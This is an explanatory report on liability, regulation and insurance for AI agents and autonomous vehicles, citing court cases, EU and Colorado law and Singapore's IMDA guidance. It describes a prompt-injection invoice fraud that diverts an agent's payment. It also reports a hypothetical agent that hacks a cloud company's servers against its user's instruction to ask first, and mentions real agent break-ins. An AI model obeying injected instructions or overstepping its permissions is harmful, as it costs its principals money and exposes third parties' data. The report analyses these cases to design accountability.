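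Crash counts are less useful before a system is in wide use. At Waymo's benchmark rate, an average human driver would have about an 83% chance of covering California's 50,000 test miles without an injury crash. Completing the test without one is therefore weak evidence that a car is safer than a person, and the DMV has to rely on the safety case the company wrote. The problem is far worse for AI catastrophes, because no regulator could wait for them to happen in order to count them. Near misses may be the best substitute for such counts. California barred Waymo from freeways before anyone was hurt, whereas the state's AI law mostly requires developers to report incidents that have already done harm.

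Many AI harms are also much harder to see than a crash. Workers can see a car in a closed lane, and anyone can film it. Even Cruise couldn't hide the injured woman, despite its strong motive to keep quiet. But when an AI system gives a patient worse advice because of their age or race, the patient and the hospital may never find out.

When thousands of cars run the same software, many of them can make the same mistake. Seven Waymo cars entered lanes under construction in one area on the same day. Seven human drivers might do that too, but their mistakes would be more independent, and correcting one driver wouldn't correct the others. Agents built on one model could likewise repeat a mistake at hundreds of hospitals before anyone noticed, even if their average error rate was low. A single update can also fix every machine that shares the software, provided that someone checks whether it worked.

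Waymo developed the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so regulators know which company to contact, and that company can take every car off a freeway at once. Control of an AI agent used in a hospital is split among the developer, a software vendor and the hospital. A regulator could still copy California's narrow restriction, for example by barring the agent from changing prescriptions while letting it book appointments, but it would need to know which hospitals use the agent and who can switch that function off. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there may be no company that can switch the function off.

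## Companies that use AI agents, and their duties, lawsuits and insurance

Most companies that use AI agents share control of them with a vendor and a developer, as the hospital does. The company that pays for an agent's mistake is often not the one that could have prevented it.

### An agent pays the wrong account

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. A fraudster emails an invoice that looks like one from the hospital's laundry company but gives a different bank account, and the agent sends $80,000 to that account.

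Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 lawyers and academics how the law should treat failures by agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) starts from what each company in the chain controls. The table applies that approach to the laundry payment.

| | What it controls | What might have stopped the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and built-in safeguards | Training the model not to obey instructions hidden in emails |
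| Vendor | The agent's tools, limits and approval features | Blocking payments to new accounts until a person approves |
| Hospital | Which tasks the agent does and who checks them | Phoning the laundry company about the new account |
| Laundry company | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The developer's precaution would help every customer, but training can't make a model completely reliable. The vendor's and the hospital's precautions are cheap and would probably have worked.

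The laundry company still hasn't received its money, so the hospital would normally have to pay again. Whether the hospital can recover the $80,000 from the vendor or developer depends mostly on their contracts. One of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

That result is reasonable here, because the hospital could have made a phone call. But the same term would apply if the model misread a genuine $8,000 invoice and paid $80,000, which the hospital could do much less to prevent. The developer would then lose little unless customers left, much as in the economic models where downstream companies carried the whole safety duty.

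An agent can also commit a company to a bad purchase. Dickinson Wright notes that, under a law nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. In Quoine v B2C2, a 2020 Singapore case, trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault, and the exchange tried to undo the trades. The majority upheld them because the programmer on the winning side hadn't known of any mistake when writing the program. A dissenting judge thought the court should ask whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error.

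That software followed fixed rules, but an agent makes choices its programmer never considered, so the programmer's knowledge is a poor guide to what anyone intended. As a precaution, IMDA suggests that a company reviewing its agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within a week.

### When the victim has no contract

Contracts bind only the people who sign them. IMDA's group therefore worked through an imaginary case in which a user, Alice, asks a personal assistant agent to book a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that stores the document with her details is down, so the agent hacks the cloud company's servers, which exposes other customers' data to identity thieves. Alice had told the agent to ask her before doing anything serious, but it reasoned that she was asleep and the class would fill up.

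To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care and caused a foreseeable kind of harm by breaching it. The vendor could reply that nobody expects a booking assistant to hack a server. Some of the group thought this defence was weak because everyone knows that agents do unexpected things. The victims would also have to establish whether the fault lay in the model, the vendor's design or Alice's instructions, and the logs and code they would need belong to other companies.

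Most of the group thought that existing law could handle many such cases. But an agent could cause harm even if everyone took reasonable care, and the victims would then get nothing. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, would close that gap. Some members objected that it treats companies that test their agents the same as companies that don't, but this seems overstated, because a company that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for.

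### Companies that blamed the software

Blaming the software hasn't so far protected a company from liability to its own customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for travel to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements.

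A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Negligence* explains that the tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline had given customers no reason to trust one part over another.

The case is often cited, but it came from a small claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. Few other customers would spend months pursuing such a small sum, so cases like this may not change much.

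In 2026 a court also held Google liable for inaccurate AI search summaries, even though Google had warned users that the summaries might be wrong, according to the Malaysian law firm Halim Hong & Quek. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that another company shares the blame, according to *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* in The Indian Express. The law therefore doesn't settle how a developer and a deployer should divide liability.

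The law on hacking by agents is less settled, because the main US computer crime statute requires intent. On 5 August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under that statute against Perplexity, whose agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on an agent that breaks in on its own initiative.

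Hugging Face has no plans to sue OpenAI over the break-in, but a non-profit and Florida's attorney general have each sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct. In October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would expose both the builders and the business users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking. If the bill passed, a business user such as a hospital could be prosecuted over an agent whose model it can't inspect.

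### A job applicant sues the vendor

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination but didn't sue any of the employers.

Workday argued that it only sells software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that if employers hand over the job of rejecting applicants, the company that does it for them can be their agent, whether it uses people or software. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who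 acts for another, and refers to Workday, not to its AI.

Lin tested Workday's argument with an imaginary vendor whose software secretly rejects every applicant who attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they wouldn't have discriminated intentionally. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

In the real case, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to sue together. In June 2026 she held that Workday is directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring, so the claim doesn't depend on proving a case against its customers, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In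 Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the wider class actions the applicants want. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them.

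This could be a strong argument against a group action. If 500 employers used 500 different settings, a test of one employer's results may show nothing about another's. But accepting the argument would make the law much less effective, since an individual applicant rarely has enough data to show that software disadvantages older people. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the company says they don't.

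Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that vendors should be liable if their software scores or ranks people, but not if it only stores applications. That seems sensible because it would give vendors a reason to test their scoring for bias, which they can do across thousands of employers at once. Employers would still be responsible for how they use the scores. Private lawsuits also matter more now because the federal government withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025 and told agencies to give disparate impact a low priority.

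### What the law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. An agent that pays invoices usually isn't. A company that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months
- put trained people in charge of overseeing it, with the authority to intervene
- stop using it and tell the provider if it appears dangerous
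- tell workers and job applicants that it is in use

These duties suit what a deployer can control. But a company that substantially changes a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's much heavier duties. A hospital that builds its own hiring agent from a vendor's kit could therefore count as a provider.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the hiring rules apply, a rejected job applicant in Europe has to rely on older discrimination and data protection law.

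Colorado went further in its 2024 AI Act, which would have made developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and assess high-risk systems every year. The state repealed the act before it took effect and passed a narrower law, due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Employers will have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, keep records and offer human review, but they won't have to look for bias in advance.

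The new law addresses the contract problem. Developers and deployers are each liable for discrimination according to their share of the fault, and neither can use an indemnity clause to shift the cost of its own violations to the other, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's transparency duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). If each rejected applicant counted as a violation, 1,000 rejections could cost up to $20 million. But xAI has challenged the law in court, and a stay on enforcement could last beyond January, according to LawFuel.

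Singapore has so far relied on guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) holds organisations that deploy agents accountable for the agents' actions. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, listing all agents in a central system and linking each one to a responsible person or department. Under the framework, an agent should never have more access than the employee it works for, and a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. If no approver is available, the agent should not go ahead.

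Approval can become a formality, so IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject what an agent proposes and how long each review takes. A reviewer who approves 500 payments in an hour spends about seven seconds on each and would probably miss the laundry company's new account.

This guidance is voluntary, but ignoring it could still cost a company money in a negligence lawsuit. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, so a voluntary standard can become evidence of what a careful company would have done.

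Surveys suggest that many deployers lack basic AI governance. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 28% of respondents at organisations using AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. Other companies may have given the job to someone else, so the figures don't show how many have nobody in charge. IBM's 2025 report on data breaches found that 63% of the organisations it studied had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Of those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for AI that staff were using without permission, and a company that doesn't check can't be sure its list of AI systems is complete.

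IBM sells security services and surveyed only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so the average company may do better. Both surveys also came before most companies had agents. They are poor evidence on whether a deployer could stop a misbehaving agent, which matters more now than having a written policy.

### What the new product liability rules leave out

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some losses back to manufacturers and their suppliers. It applies to products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's maker can also be liable, and that could include the developer of the underlying AI model.

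Suppose a hospital's agent tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. The patient could sue the vendor, and a court could order the vendor to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume that the product was defective. The vendor's terms of use wouldn't protect it, because the Directive doesn't let manufacturers exclude this liability to injured people by contract.

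The Directive would not cover the laundry payment or the rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that people don't use for work, but not discrimination or purely financial losses by themselves, and companies can't claim under it. A separate proposal would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

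American courts are moving in a similar direction case by case. Dickinson Wright reports that in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead.

### How insurance could make deployers safer

Suppose a hospital's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of leaking patients' records and doing $1 million of harm, for which the hospital would be liable. An approval step that costs $5,000 a year would halve the risk. Without insurance, the hospital would save an average of $10,000 a year in liability, so it should add the step. If the hospital buys insurance at a fixed price, the insurer gets that saving instead, and the hospital has less reason to add the step.

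An insurer can restore the incentive by charging $10,000 less to hospitals that have the approval step. It can also make the step a condition of paying claims, or send someone to check. American boiler insurers in the nineteenth century employed engineers to inspect the boilers they covered.

So far this only repairs a problem that insurance created. But insurance can make a company safer than it would be without insurance if the insurer has learned from other clients' claims which precautions work. It can also help with Shavell's problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. The approval step would save an uninsured clinic worth $200,000 only $2,000 a year, so the clinic wouldn't pay $5,000 for it. If the law made the clinic insure against the full $1 million, the $10,000 discount on its premium would make the step worth paying for.

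Nuclear power is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Besides the insurer that charges less for well-graded plants, Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, lenders' rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well a nuclear operator manages risk, not just whether it meets the legal minimum. AI insurance is too new to show the same effect, and insurers have few past claims to base prices on.

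### Why insurers are pulling back

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so a cyber policy might cover a leak that an agent caused because nothing in the wording ruled it out. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers go further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if AI is involved.

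The effect on a hospital depends on which of its insurance policies changes. General liability insurance mostly covers injuries and property damage, so it wouldn't normally have paid for the laundry fraud anyway. Cyber insurance and cover for professional errors may still pay for some AI losses, according to Jones Day (2026). Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system that can "create content or responses", as quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so a court might have to decide whether a score for a job applicant is a response.

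A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since May 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies from Lloyd's of London that pay when someone sues a business over an AI product that performed badly. Fenwick, another law firm, says AI exclusions are more common than new cover.

Insurers have good reason to worry about AI agents, even fairly safe ones, because one fault can affect many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay about $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. But if all the clients use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that hits all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year with a faulty update. The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer with only $20 million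 in reserve would go bankrupt.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single AI provider's mistake that led to thousands of losses at once.

An insurer can limit its losses from a model failure that affects many clients at once by capping what it pays in total or by choosing clients that use different models. Choosing such clients won't spread the risk very far, because there are only a few frontier developers. The insurer also can't do much to prevent the failure, since it can inspect a hospital's approval step but has no right to examine the developer's model.

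Compulsory insurance for developers would put insurers in a better position to demand to see a developer's tests before agreeing to cover it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional panel in October 2026 discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Even with such a scheme, the largest losses would probably exceed what any insurer could pay.
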